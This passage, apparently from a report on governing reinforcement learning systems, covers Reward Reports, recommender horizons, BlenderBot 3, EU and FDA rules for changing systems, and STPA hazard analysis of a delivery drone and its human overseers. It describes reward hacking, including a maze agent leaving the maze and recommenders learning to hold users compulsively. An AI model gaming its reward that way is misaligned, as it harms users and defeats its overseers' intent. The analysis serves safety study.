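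A manager can also set a horizon without changing g. Suppose the company compares the two policies in a live trial and keeps the one with more total minutes. Policy A leads after one week, with about 60 minutes per original user to B's 54, but policy B leads after two weeks, with 105 to A's 102. The length of the trial therefore determines which policy the company keeps, and the manager may have chosen that length just to meet a release date.

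A longer horizon does not necessarily protect users either. A third policy might also earn 8 minutes a day but keep 99.5% of users because they find it hard to stop. With g at 0.99, its total is about 535, higher than either of the other two. Gilbert and colleagues worry in particular that a recommender that plans further ahead could learn to spot when someone is about to leave and show whatever keeps them there. To tell loyalty from compulsion, the company would need a measure that is not in the reward, such as asking former heavy users whether they regret the time they spent. It would also need someone with the authority to act on the answer.

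### Rewards on a social platform

The white paper's simplest case of reward hacking is an agent that has to get through a maze. At each step it receives

r = −‖x − x_d‖²

where x is its position and x_d is the exit. The reward rises as the agent gets closer to the exit, so an agent that can leave the maze and walk around the outside will do so. The designer wanted it to solve the maze and rewarded it for being near the end.

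Watch time has the same weakness when used to measure whether people value what they see. Gilbert and colleagues point out that YouTube reached its goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, with more than 70% of views coming from recommendations, while critics accused it of promoting disturbing children's videos and radicalising viewers. They expect RL to make such problems worse, because it could shape a user's behaviour over many sessions as well as predict the user's next click. They regard TikTok as an early sign of this, since its users mostly interact with the algorithm rather than with each other.

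This evidence is suggestive at best. The platforms discussed in the white paper were not running full RL systems, and the paper raises the question of whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos or from the decision to optimise a bad metric. If the videos alone cause the instability, a better reward would help only a little.

Designers can find out which parts of a reward drive behaviour through an ablation study, in which they remove one component at a time, retrain the system and compare the results. A platform could remove watch-time from a reward that also includes likes and shares, and see whether outrage becomes less common. The white paper adds that several reward functions may pass such a test while reflecting different ideas of the designer's job. It compares building a dishwasher, which changes how the kitchen works, with teaching a child to wash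 dishes by hand, which leaves the kitchen as it was. Someone still has to choose between such approaches, and an ablation study does not show who that should be.

### Information on the road

Designers leave out information to make training faster or cheaper. A car approaching a four-way stop could track pedestrians' eyes, drivers' hand signals and the sound of horns, or it could just keep a set distance from everything, which is much easier to train. Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot software, while its competitor Waymo combined cameras with radar and laser sensors. Gilbert and colleagues criticise Tesla for not publishing how the change affected following distance, safety or cost, which left outsiders unable to judge it, though they do not claim that Tesla chose wrongly.

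The risk grows with the size of the fleet. A few cars that ignore hand signals are a nuisance, and the people around them can complain or adapt. If one company's cars fill a city, cyclists and pedestrians may have to behave in ways the cars' sensors can detect, and the city may redesign junctions to suit the cars. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of a self-driving company, suggesting that developers work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" rather than build AI for rare behaviour such as hopping on a pogo stick. Something similar happened when cars first became common. Pedestrians who crossed where they liked came to count as jaywalkers, and pedestrians largely gave up control of the street.

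The white paper calls this regulatory capture, a term that usually means an agency serving the industry it is supposed to regulate. Here the company may not need to influence any official. It becomes the regulator in practice because its list of sensor inputs determines who can use the road safely. An assessor who tested the policy only on its existing inputs would probably miss this, because the excluded people would not appear in the test.

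### Several learners on one grid

A power grid is more predictable than a social network because electricity follows known physical laws, but its buyers and sellers react to one another. If a hundred thousand car chargers each learn to buy power at the cheapest hour, they may all switch on at once and turn that hour into a new peak. Each charger is doing what it was rewarded for, but the price is no longer a useful guide to when the grid has power to spare.

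This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines act to influence it. Gilbert and colleagues cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars. Training agents together can help, because each learns to anticipate the others' moves, but it can also speed up their reactions until human regulators have no time to step in.

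The main example from energy is the 2016 blackout in South Australia. Storms and low output from wind farms cut the state's supply, so the network automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria. The extra flow overloaded the line between the two states, which cut South Australia off and brought down its whole grid. The rules did not make clear what each company had to do in abnormal conditions, and communication between the companies broke down.

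The blackout is better evidence for ring-fencing losses, one of the white paper's three safeguards, than for Goodhart's law, which it illustrates poorly because no RL system was involved and nobody seems to have gamed a metric. Ring-fencing keeps trouble in one part of a network from spreading beyond a set limit. The other two safeguards are to show that training several agents together beats simpler methods, and to tell regulators how many simulated environments the developer used and what range of situations they covered.

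Google had already used RL to cool its data centres, within limits set by human operators (a later section covers how people run such a controller). The white paper finds little danger in this kind of optimisation as long as everyone agrees what the grid is for, but people often disagree about that. The same controller that saves money by shifting demand could cut off poor households at peak hours or give them cheaper power, and its accuracy does not determine which of these a city should want.

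### What goes into a Reward Report

In a second paper the group turned its proposal into a template with worked examples. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the document into six parts:

- *System details* names who runs the system, gives the dates on which the reward was in use and provides a contact.
- *Optimization intent* covers the goal, the horizon, the metrics inside the reward, the metrics that people watch but leave out of it, and known ways in which it fails.
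- *Institutional interface* lists the agencies and groups affected, the explanations they receive and how they can contest a decision.
- *Implementation* describes the reward function and how the designers weighted its parts, along with the observations, algorithm and data.
- *Evaluation* reports the tests and how far they apply to real use.
- *System maintenance* sets out how often to review the report, which events require an earlier review, and a log of changes.

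A model card, a widely used format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a finished model's recommended uses, scores and known ethical problems. It mainly helps other engineers decide whether the model suits a new product. A Reward Report describes one deployment. The system's designers begin it before release, record the options they rejected, and update it as they learn what the system does. The change log is the main difference, because it lets a reader compare what the designers expected with what happened.

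Designers choose and justify a schedule for updating the Reward Report. Certain events should also trigger an update between scheduled reviews. For example, Gilbert and colleagues suggest updating the report when a safety metric crosses a threshold or when a group with the right to demand an audit requests one.

To show how this could work, they invented a deployment on a real freeway exit in California. An RL controller recommends speeds and lanes to automated cars so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The state transport department runs it and meets officials from Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. The reward at time t is

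r(t) = 25 − |25 − v(t)| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ(t), 0)

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap, in seconds, between automated car i and the vehicle in front. At 20 metres per second, with one automated car half a second behind the next vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. Widening that dangerous gap to a full second would earn only as much as speeding up the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. Crashes end the simulation early and so cost the controller future reward, but a city official who saw this arithmetic might still ask for a larger penalty.

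The discount factor in the example is 0.999 per step of 0.2 seconds, so a reward loses half its weight in just over two minutes. If the same factor were applied once a day, as in the video app, this would take almost two years. A reader can therefore learn very little from the factor without knowing the step length. The example also divides an hour of simulation into 1,800 steps, when the correct figure is 18,000. Errors like this are a reason to have someone outside the team check the document.

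In the invented log, a fault then emerges over several reviews. In February the officials lengthen the modelled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres because real traffic is doing worse than the simulation predicted. In April they notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles, and add a metric to track this. In May they record a sharp fall in diesel traffic at the exit but change nothing. In June residents of nearby Emeryville complain about trucks on their streets. The officials reread the log, connect the complaints to the fall in diesel traffic, and set up a task force.

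The reward function does not include diesel engines or side streets, so the controller could have kept scoring well. The log helped officials find the cause, but only after they had seen the warning twice and residents had complained. That delay makes the example more convincing, but it is still fictional, and a real agency might keep a worse log or argue about what it meant.

Some of the triggers for a new report in this example are organisational. They include a large change of staff in either city's public works department and a change in the schedule of meetings. The reason seems to be that an assessment depends partly on what the people overseeing the system know, so it may no longer hold when they leave.

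### The BlenderBot 3 report

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 online, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that was meant to improve through conversations with the public. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down and choose a reason for disliking it, such as that it was rude or off topic. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3 using Meta's published papers and help from the chatbot's designers.

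The report describes several possible goals but doesn't settle their order of priority. Meta might want the bot to keep a conversation going, to learn from users, or to do some of both within safety limits. Some measures of success were still undecided in September 2022, after the public release. According to the report's reward details, the reward was based on minimising safety risk. It is hard to tell from this how Meta would choose between a safer bot and one that people enjoyed more. The entry on how Meta measured the components of the reward has no answer.

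Users gave feedback on few of the large model's messages. They gave a thumbs up to about 4%, and flagged 1.15% as off topic and 1.1% as nonsensical or incorrect. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people reacted only to very good or very bad messages, so the bot may have been less helpful than these figures suggest. Because Meta planned to train on the feedback, this gap in the feedback could affect both the next version and the company's tests of it.

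Paid testers could not fully make up for this. They rated BlenderBot 3 as more knowledgeable than its predecessors, with a score of about 46% against 23% for the second version, but their conversations lasted only 15 messages. Meta found that the testers agreed with 70% of ordinary users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The testers were less likely than users to call messages from the smaller version of the bot rude, and more likely to call them off topic.

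According to the report's section on maintenance, Meta had not said how often it would retrain the bot or what would prompt it to do so. The report speculates that a public scandal might force an update, as the scandal could resemble the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users coaxed into offensive statements in 2016. Affected people had no clear way to object other than the dislike button and a public code repository with uneven response times. Meta had not updated the bot as of January 2023.

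None of these gaps proves that BlenderBot 3 was dangerous. Meta was unusually open about it, and users could click on a message to see whether the bot had searched the internet or drawn on its memory. But Meta released a system whose selling point was that it would change, without telling the public when or why it would do so, and testing the model on any one day would not have revealed this problem.

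### Adoption and disclosure

There is no public sign that any developer has adopted the Reward Reports format for its own product. A January 2026 copy of the project's team page listed academics and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but named no developer that uses the reports. On its home page, the project acknowledges open questions about which applications the framework suits.

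In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert argues that private companies run the most influential RL systems with little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". He invites volunteers to write reports. Outsiders can do this reasonably well for an open research project. The report on MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, gives the whole reward in one line, with a weight of 0.9 on the predicted rating and 0.1 on recent popularity. It also notes that the system plans only one step ahead and records when popularity was added to the formula. Volunteers could not write a comparable report on a commercial feed without the company's help.

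Companies that build large language models now publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. These cards cover reward hacking in more detail than the rewards themselves. According to OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, the company trained its reasoning models with RL and, in some settings, rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete a task. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports how much less often those models wrote code that merely passed the tests. Neither card lists every part of the reward with its weight, or names who approved the balance. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, which describes rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. A commercial developer can evidently disclose this kind of information, although simple rules are easier to publish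 than a reward model trained on human ratings.

Researchers have asked for more disclosure. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argues that developers should release reward models, at least in part, so that others can work out how to evaluate them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists details for companies to disclose, including how they chose and trained the people who rate answers and how they guarded against poisoned feedback. Because some details could help an attacker, it suggests sharing those privately with auditors. Recommender platforms would probably object that publishing the exact reward would help spammers exploit it, and private disclosure to auditors could answer that objection too.

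*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (September 2026) makes a similar proposal for an "evidence card" that lists every component of the reward, its scale and timing, and the people who helped choose it. Researchers would also have to change an important weight or the horizon and report the result. This requirement improves on the original template, under which developers only have to compare alternatives where applicable. In the video app, the test would have immediately exposed the switch from policy A to policy B.

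### Three legal routes

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match three of their four risks to branches of American law. They pair regulatory capture with antitrust law, which limits private power over a market. A company whose cars dominate a city's roads might become a common carrier, with a duty to serve everyone fairly. Or it might have to keep its cars' sensing open to public inspection so that it does not shut out cyclists. A Reward Report would show which alternatives the company considered and rejected, so a regulator could ask whether a less restrictive design would have worked.

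Reward hacking raises questions of liability, the law of who pays for harm. Under strict liability a producer pays even if it was careful, while under negligence the injured person must usually show that the harm was foreseeable. A fleet might learn to exploit the traffic signals in a residential area. The designers may have failed to record this behaviour, the city may have approved the fleet despite a written warning, or the operator may have hidden the warning from the city. A dated report would help a court work out which of these happened.

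Companies also have a reason not to write a Reward Report. Once a designer has written down a risk, it is easier to call that risk foreseeable, and the white paper accepts that greater transparency could shift liability towards the producer. Unless a court or regulator treats missing records as a failure in their own right, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to write as little as possible. That would help explain why the format has no commercial users despite having few obvious technical difficulties.

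The third route is administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and justify decisions. The white paper pairs it with Goodhart's law and exo-feedback. If a city buys an RL system to decide which businesses to close in an epidemic, the officials and the supplier might not fully understand the result. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, two scholars of AI and law, have proposed holding some suppliers to the constitutional limits that bind the government. Courts would ask whether the supplier performs a traditional function of the state, whether the state pressed it to act, or whether the two are closely entwined.

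The white paper gives no legal route for addressing inappropriate flow, even though this is the risk that comes with the choice of horizon. Privacy law would cover part of it, but a company can change its discount factor without collecting new data. The three routes it does give are arguments about how courts could extend existing doctrines, and it cites no case in which a court has applied them to an RL system.

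### Duties for systems that change after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes some rules that deal directly with systems that keep changing. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity, so the Act could cover a freeway or grid controller of the kind the white paper describes. The provider must keep technical documentation of its main design choices, including what it designed the system to optimise for. This is also the central subject of a Reward Report, but the provider gives the documentation to the authorities and need not publish it. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had a similar duty since August 2025, and their documentation is also meant for regulators rather than the public.

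Three other parts of the Act bear on changing systems:

- *Feedback loops.* If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developer must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.
- *Human oversight.* The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
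- *Substantial modification.* A change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Learning within limits that the provider set and documented in advance does not.

In the freeway example, retraining every six weeks could go ahead without a new assessment if the provider had described it from the start and tested its limits. Adding a reward term for diesel vehicles might require a new assessment. The rule on feedback loops would probably not have caught the original fault, because the trucks went to streets where the controller had no sensors, so they never fed back into its data as biased input. The Act's concept of feedback is narrower than the white paper's concept of exo-feedback.

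None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as road traffic, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

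Recommender systems are mostly absent from the high-risk list, but the EU's Digital Services Act already covers them. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommendations and why some count for more than others. A platform could probably meet this duty by listing watch history and likes, without mentioning the horizon. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their recommenders, including risks to mental health, every year and again before releasing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

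American law goes furthest for medical devices. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the manufacturer describe in the plan the specific changes it intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change. It also recommends that the manufacturer assess the changes' benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The guidance covers updates the software makes automatically as well as those engineers install.

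The plan works best when the manufacturer can define a good update in advance. A company might get approval to retrain a dosing adviser on data from new hospitals, as long as its error rate stays below a fixed limit. Changing the reward from survival at 30 days to survival at one year would be harder to fit into the plan, because the old limit may no longer measure what the device is trained to achieve. The FDA's reviewers would need to know the time horizon of the reward before they could judge whether the new version was still the device they had approved.

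## A delivery drone: hazard analysis from the policy up to the regulator

A Reward Report or a change control plan covers risks that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured way of working out how a system could cause harm. In April 2026, Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted one such method to RL and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. Their tests show how the drone's policy handles wind and trees, but their analysis leaves out the people who decide when the drone flies.

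### STPA step by step

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that could fail. STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also looks for accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also normally responded when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

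An analysis of the lander would go through these steps:

1. *Losses.* The people with a stake in the system list what they cannot accept losing, such as a life, a vehicle or, in this case, the mission.
2. *Hazards.* The analysts list the hazards that could lead to these losses. A lander that reaches the ground too fast is a hazard, but a faulty sensor is only a possible cause of one.
3. *Control structure.* They draw who or what commands each process, and what information comes back. The software commands the engines, and the leg sensors report touchdown. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
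4. *Unsafe control actions.* They go through each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Here, the software shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air.
5. *Loss scenarios.* They work backwards to explain how this could happen. The legs unfold, the sensors report touchdown, and the software's process model is now wrong.
6. *Safety requirements.* They turn each finding into a rule. The software must not shut down the engines above the surface, so it must disregard signals that the legs produce while unfolding.

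The handbook groups these into four main steps, because analysts write requirements throughout.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when the system needs it, or given when it causes harm. It can come too early, too late or out of order. If it lasts for some time, it can stop too soon or go on too long. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. They insist that each entry state the actual circumstances. "The software shuts down the engines when it believes it has landed" is a poor entry because it mixes the unsafe action with its cause.

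STPA assumes the worst case, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a backup would probably prevent the accident. The method also treats people as controllers, and the handbook applies it to whole organisations. In one of its examples, project managers earn more for meeting schedules and budgets than for safety, and hardly anyone supervises the contractors.

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found everything that older methods found in every comparison, plus many more scenarios, at a much lower cost. But STPA is their own method, and their handbook refers readers to a workshop website instead of citing particular studies. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and notes that most software developers lack the expertise for it.

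### How RL-STPA changes the method

Senczyszyn and colleagues' version, RL-STPA, keeps the losses and hazards but replaces the control structure with a list of subtasks. A conventional drone has separate modules for navigation and stability, which an analyst can draw and examine, but an RL drone may have a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Engineers still train the network on the whole mission, but they test it one subtask at a time. To identify the subtasks, they can divide the flight by time, group situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar, or ask experts.

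They then disturb the drone during each phase and see what goes wrong, which is called perturbation testing. The framework suggests these ranges:

| Part disturbed | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Slow response | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Actuators | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
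| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (about 18 m/s) |
| Surroundings | Fog density | 0 to 1 |
| Surroundings | Moving obstacles | None given |

Testing every combination would take a very long time. Six values for each of the seven numerical ranges make 279,936 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take about 5.6 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore propose focusing on the combinations that matter most, and accept that this may miss rare failures.

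The tests show the conditions in which the drone can fly safely and what to change in training. If landings fail in strong wind, for example, engineers can add more wind to the simulator and penalise hard touchdowns. They then retrain and retest the policy until it meets the requirements.

### The drone study

The simulated drone had to carry a package through a forest. Senczyszyn and colleagues modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter, and gave it GPS, motion sensors and a laser scanner that measures distance. It could fly at up to 15 metres per second, had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and had to deliver the package within 0.5 m of the target. They listed four losses:

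- L-1: death or injury of a person
- L-2: property damage
- L-3: damage to the drone, or its destruction
- L-4: loss of the mission objective

They also listed three hazards:

- H-1: the drone violates its minimum separation from obstacles, including other aircraft
- H-2: the drone fails to reach its destination
- H-3: the drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre

The study gives two system-level constraints for H-1. The drone must keep its minimum distance of 0.25 m, and if it comes closer, something must detect this and prevent a collision.

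They trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. In this test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and has to reach a point equally far away on the other side. To score how well it keeps its distance, the study uses the penalty

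−5 × (m − d)/m

where m is the minimum separation and d is the measured distance to the obstacle. With m at 0.25 m, a drone that passes 0.10 m from a trunk scores −3, and one that touches it scores −5.

The success rate fell sharply as the wind grew stronger:

| Wind speed | Success rate in obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

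With no wind and three trees instead of one, it was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak with three trees, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in wind.

They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. The results do not support this well. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 m of the tree. Such flights still counted as successes because the drone got past, so a 100% success rate included occurrences of H-1, the hazard that the separation rule is meant to prevent.

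The sample is also small, at 20 flights per condition. A drone that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20. In a forest, a drone with a 95% chance of passing each tree at 4.5 m/s would get past 20 trees only about 36% of the time, if the chances are independent.

### What retraining achieved

In the next round of training, Senczyszyn and colleagues added 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper gives no results from this round. The only published outcome is in earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, where Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

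The 55% improvement comes from the obstacle-avoidance test, so it does not describe a whole delivery. The slides label the condition "heavy wind", but the paper gives 55% for medium wind (9 m/s) and 40% for heavy wind (18 m/s). The slides also show the drone keeping its minimum separation in the baseline test, which the paper contradicts, and they do not state whether the retrained drone kept its distance.

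Suppose the 95% figure holds at 9 m/s, and a delivery company responds by raising its wind limit from 4.5 m/s to 9 m/s. The success rate at the limit would be the same as before, so retraining would let the company fly on more days without making flights at the limit any safer. Keeping the old limit would probably add a margin of safety. A manager would choose between the two, but RL-STPA does not include managers in its analysis.

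### Why the control structure disappeared

Senczyszyn and colleagues replaced the control structure because ordinary STPA relies on individual commands that an analyst can examine in context, while an RL policy spreads its control logic across a neural network. Applying STPA directly would mean examining every combination of state and action, and there are far too many when speeds and positions vary continuously. They therefore look for loss scenarios by experiment.

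This is a good reason to experiment on the policy, but it does not apply to the levels above it. A decision to send a drone out in a gale is a single command from an identifiable person, however the network works. STPA already deals with opaque controllers. Analysts cannot read a pilot's mind, so they examine the pilot's commands, procedures and instruments. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a similar case for large AI models, because hazards can arise from interactions in the system around a model even while researchers are still studying how the model works internally.

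Senczyszyn and colleagues could have kept the control structure and used their experiments to fill in the box marked "policy". Without the control structure, the analysis does not cover who measures the wind, who knows the 4.5 m/s limit or who can cancel the flight.

The 2025 slides place RL-STPA within a longer qualification process that includes approving and deploying the trained agent. However, the hazard analysis does not cover who approves the agent or what that person knows.

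### Developers and updates as part of the structure

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most modelled only the system in operation. By their table, just two also modelled its development. They propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure by treating developers as controllers. Their example is an RL system that brakes a car automatically. One unsafe control action is a developer forgetting to include a secondary goal in the reward function, which may cause the trained system to brake wrongly.

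DeepSTPA would have suited the drone study, which traced the failures in wind to a lack of wind in training. In STPA terms, the developers started training without a condition the drone would meet in use. DeepSTPA also examines each layer of the neural network. Qi and colleagues rate its results as comprehensive and those of ordinary STPA as partial, but this is their own rating, and they acknowledge that DeepSTPA is slower and harder.

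Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, consider systems that change themselves in use. They draw the part that makes the changes as a separate controller, because it can cause a hazard too. They also sort changes into four types, which could apply to a delivery drone as follows:

- Type 0 changes do not affect safety. The drone might send maintenance data less often.
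- Type I changes choose from options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions, such as two cruising speeds.
- Type II changes choose from options that are safe only in some conditions. The drone might switch to a faster policy after checking that the wind is light.
- Type III changes cannot be shown to be safe in advance, so the system has to assess them as it runs. A policy that keeps learning from its deliveries would be in this group. The one in the study would not, because it stays fixed between rounds of training.

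### The same drone with its institutions restored

This example places the drone back in an ordinary STPA control structure. The company and its arrangements are invented, but the losses, hazards and wind limit come from the study.

```
                        REGULATOR
   permits, limits,     |       ^   flight records,
   suspensions          v       |   incident reports
                    DELIVERY COMPANY
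   flight orders,       |       ^   alarms, near misses,
   wind limit, rosters  v       |   cancelled flights
                    REMOTE SUPERVISOR
   launch, hold,        |       ^   position, wind,
   return, land         v       |   distance to obstacles
                         POLICY
   motor commands       |       ^   laser, GPS and
                        v       |   motion readings
                        AIRCRAFT
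```

The downward arrows are commands and the upward arrows are feedback. One link skips a level because the company installs new versions of the policy directly. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, and as Leveson and Thomas point out, the person or machine at the other end may not receive the command or may not obey it.

RL-STPA examines the lowest two boxes. The three above them yield at least six unsafe control actions:

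| Controller | Unsafe control action | Hazards | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Orders a flight when the wind on the route is above 4.5 m/s | H-1, H-2, H-3 | The company must not order a flight unless the wind along the whole route will stay within the tested range until the drone lands. |
| Company | Installs a retrained policy before anyone has tested it on all three subtasks | H-1, H-2, H-3 | The company must repeat every test on each new version, and someone outside the training team must approve it. |
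| Company | Ends extra monitoring of a new policy before the drones have flown in windy weather | H-1, H-3 | The company must continue the monitoring until the drones have completed a set number of flights near the wind limit. |
| Supervisor | Does not order a return or landing when the wind rises above the limit during a flight | H-1, H-3 | The supervisor must give the order within 60 seconds. |
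| Supervisor | Orders an immediate landing while people are below the drone | H-4 | The supervisor must confirm that the ground is clear before ordering a landing. |
| Regulator | Restores a suspended permit before the company has corrected the fault | H-1, H-2, H-3 | The regulator must examine test results from the corrected system first. |

No hazard on the original list covers the order to land above people. H-1 concerns obstacles and other aircraft, and H-2 concerns a failed delivery. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider a new hazard when an unsafe action does not fit the list, so the table adds H-4: the drone descends onto ground that people or vehicles are using.

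### From unsafe commands to their causes

The company could order a flight in excessive wind for several reasons. Its weather station might stand in a sheltered clearing and read 4 m/s while the wind above the trees is 7 m/s. The dispatch software might still use the aircraft maker's limit of 10 m/s instead of the 4.5 m/s limit in the engineers' test report. Or the dispatcher might know both limits and send the drone anyway because her bonus depends on on-time deliveries.

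These causes need different remedies: a wind sensor on the route, a single record of the limit that the dispatch software must use, and a different bonus. Training the policy in stronger wind would make all three errors less dangerous for a while, but it would not stop the company from exceeding the next limit in the same way.

Whether the supervisor can meet the 60-second limit depends on staffing. Suppose one person watches 20 drones and needs 30 seconds to deal with each. If the wind rises for all of them at once, the last drone waits nine and a half minutes, long enough to fly more than 8 km at its top speed. To meet the requirement, the company could give each supervisor no more than two drones, or provide one command that recalls them all. But a recall might send 20 drones to the same landing pad at once, another case of H-1, so the analysts would have to add the new command to the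 diagram and examine it.

Requirements also rest on assumptions that can go out of date. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition changed over the years and it contributed to two explosions, but the designers of a new plant still treated it as inert. That plant later had a serious accident. Leveson and Thomas recommend monitoring such assumptions for early signs of trouble. The drone company could measure how long supervisors take to answer alarms, and repeat the wind tests whenever it fits a heavier battery.

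The regulator's part of the diagram resembles rules that the United States is now preparing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly used case-by-case exemptions for commercial drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Its proposed rule would allow such flights routinely and set standards for certifying operators and for detecting and avoiding other aircraft (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the final version will also cover authorisations, separation distances, information-sharing and record-keeping. The first two would be commands in the diagram, and the last two would provide feedback. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

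Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some airspace. This would make the aircraft's pilot another controller, one who does not work for the delivery company and may not see a small drone in time. Preventing H-1 would then depend partly on that pilot, which tests of the policy against trees would not cover.

Full STPA takes a lot of work. The diagram and the link for installing policies contain 11 kinds of command above the policy, so checking each for the four kinds of unsafe action means asking 44 questions before explaining any of the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest using a language model to draft parts of the analysis. For an app that recommends hiking trails, they used GPT-4o to help list 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The handbook recommends no more than about ten hazards.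 A model can broaden the search and reduce the work, but people with the right expertise still have to decide which entries matter.

### Asking what the overseer sees

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) offers a lighter method for RL systems that control physical machinery. Its framework, SAFE-RL, consists of 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. Developers have to support each answer with evidence. The framework uses questions because a safety case, which argues that a system is safe, can reinforce bias in favour of its claims.

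Unlike RL-STPA, SAFE-RL asks directly about the human overseer. It covers whether a person can take control, what that person sees during operation, and whether there will be enough information to investigate a failure. Three RL specialists applied it to systems from their own work. Their published answers to two of the questions differed considerably:

| System | Can it detect situations unlike its training? | Does it highlight critical factors for the overseer? |
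|---|---|---|
| Drones that avoid obstacles and one another | Yes. It compares new observations with the training data and raises an alert when values pass set thresholds. | Yes. A display will show planned paths, minimum separation distances, errors, and whether a drone is stuck and needs a fail-safe. |
| Drones that plan efficient routes and save battery power | Unsure. The specialist assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. | Yes. The overseer will see possible paths, the system's confidence and the risk of something entering the path. |
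| Small autonomous ground vehicles | Yes. An algorithm detects an adversary. | Not applicable. Nobody oversees the vehicles in use except the people training them. |

These are self-assessments, and two of the three specialists were co-authors of the framework. Some answers describe features the system "will" have, and the paper reports no test of whether an overseer made better decisions with them. The exercise did expose uncertainty about anomaly detection in the second system, which a success rate alone might have hidden.

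The first system's display would help the supervisor in the worked example because it shows separation distances and warns when a drone needs help. It would not help much if she had to watch 20 drones or had no authority to refuse a flight. SAFE-RL covers the operator but largely leaves out the company that sets her workload.

As the answer for the ground vehicles shows, a developer can mark the question about the overseer as not applicable and move on. An STPA diagram would still need a controller for the commands to stop or recall a vehicle, so the analysts would have to work out who or what gives those commands when nobody is watching.

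## Sepsis treatment advice: a safety case and the clinicians who use it

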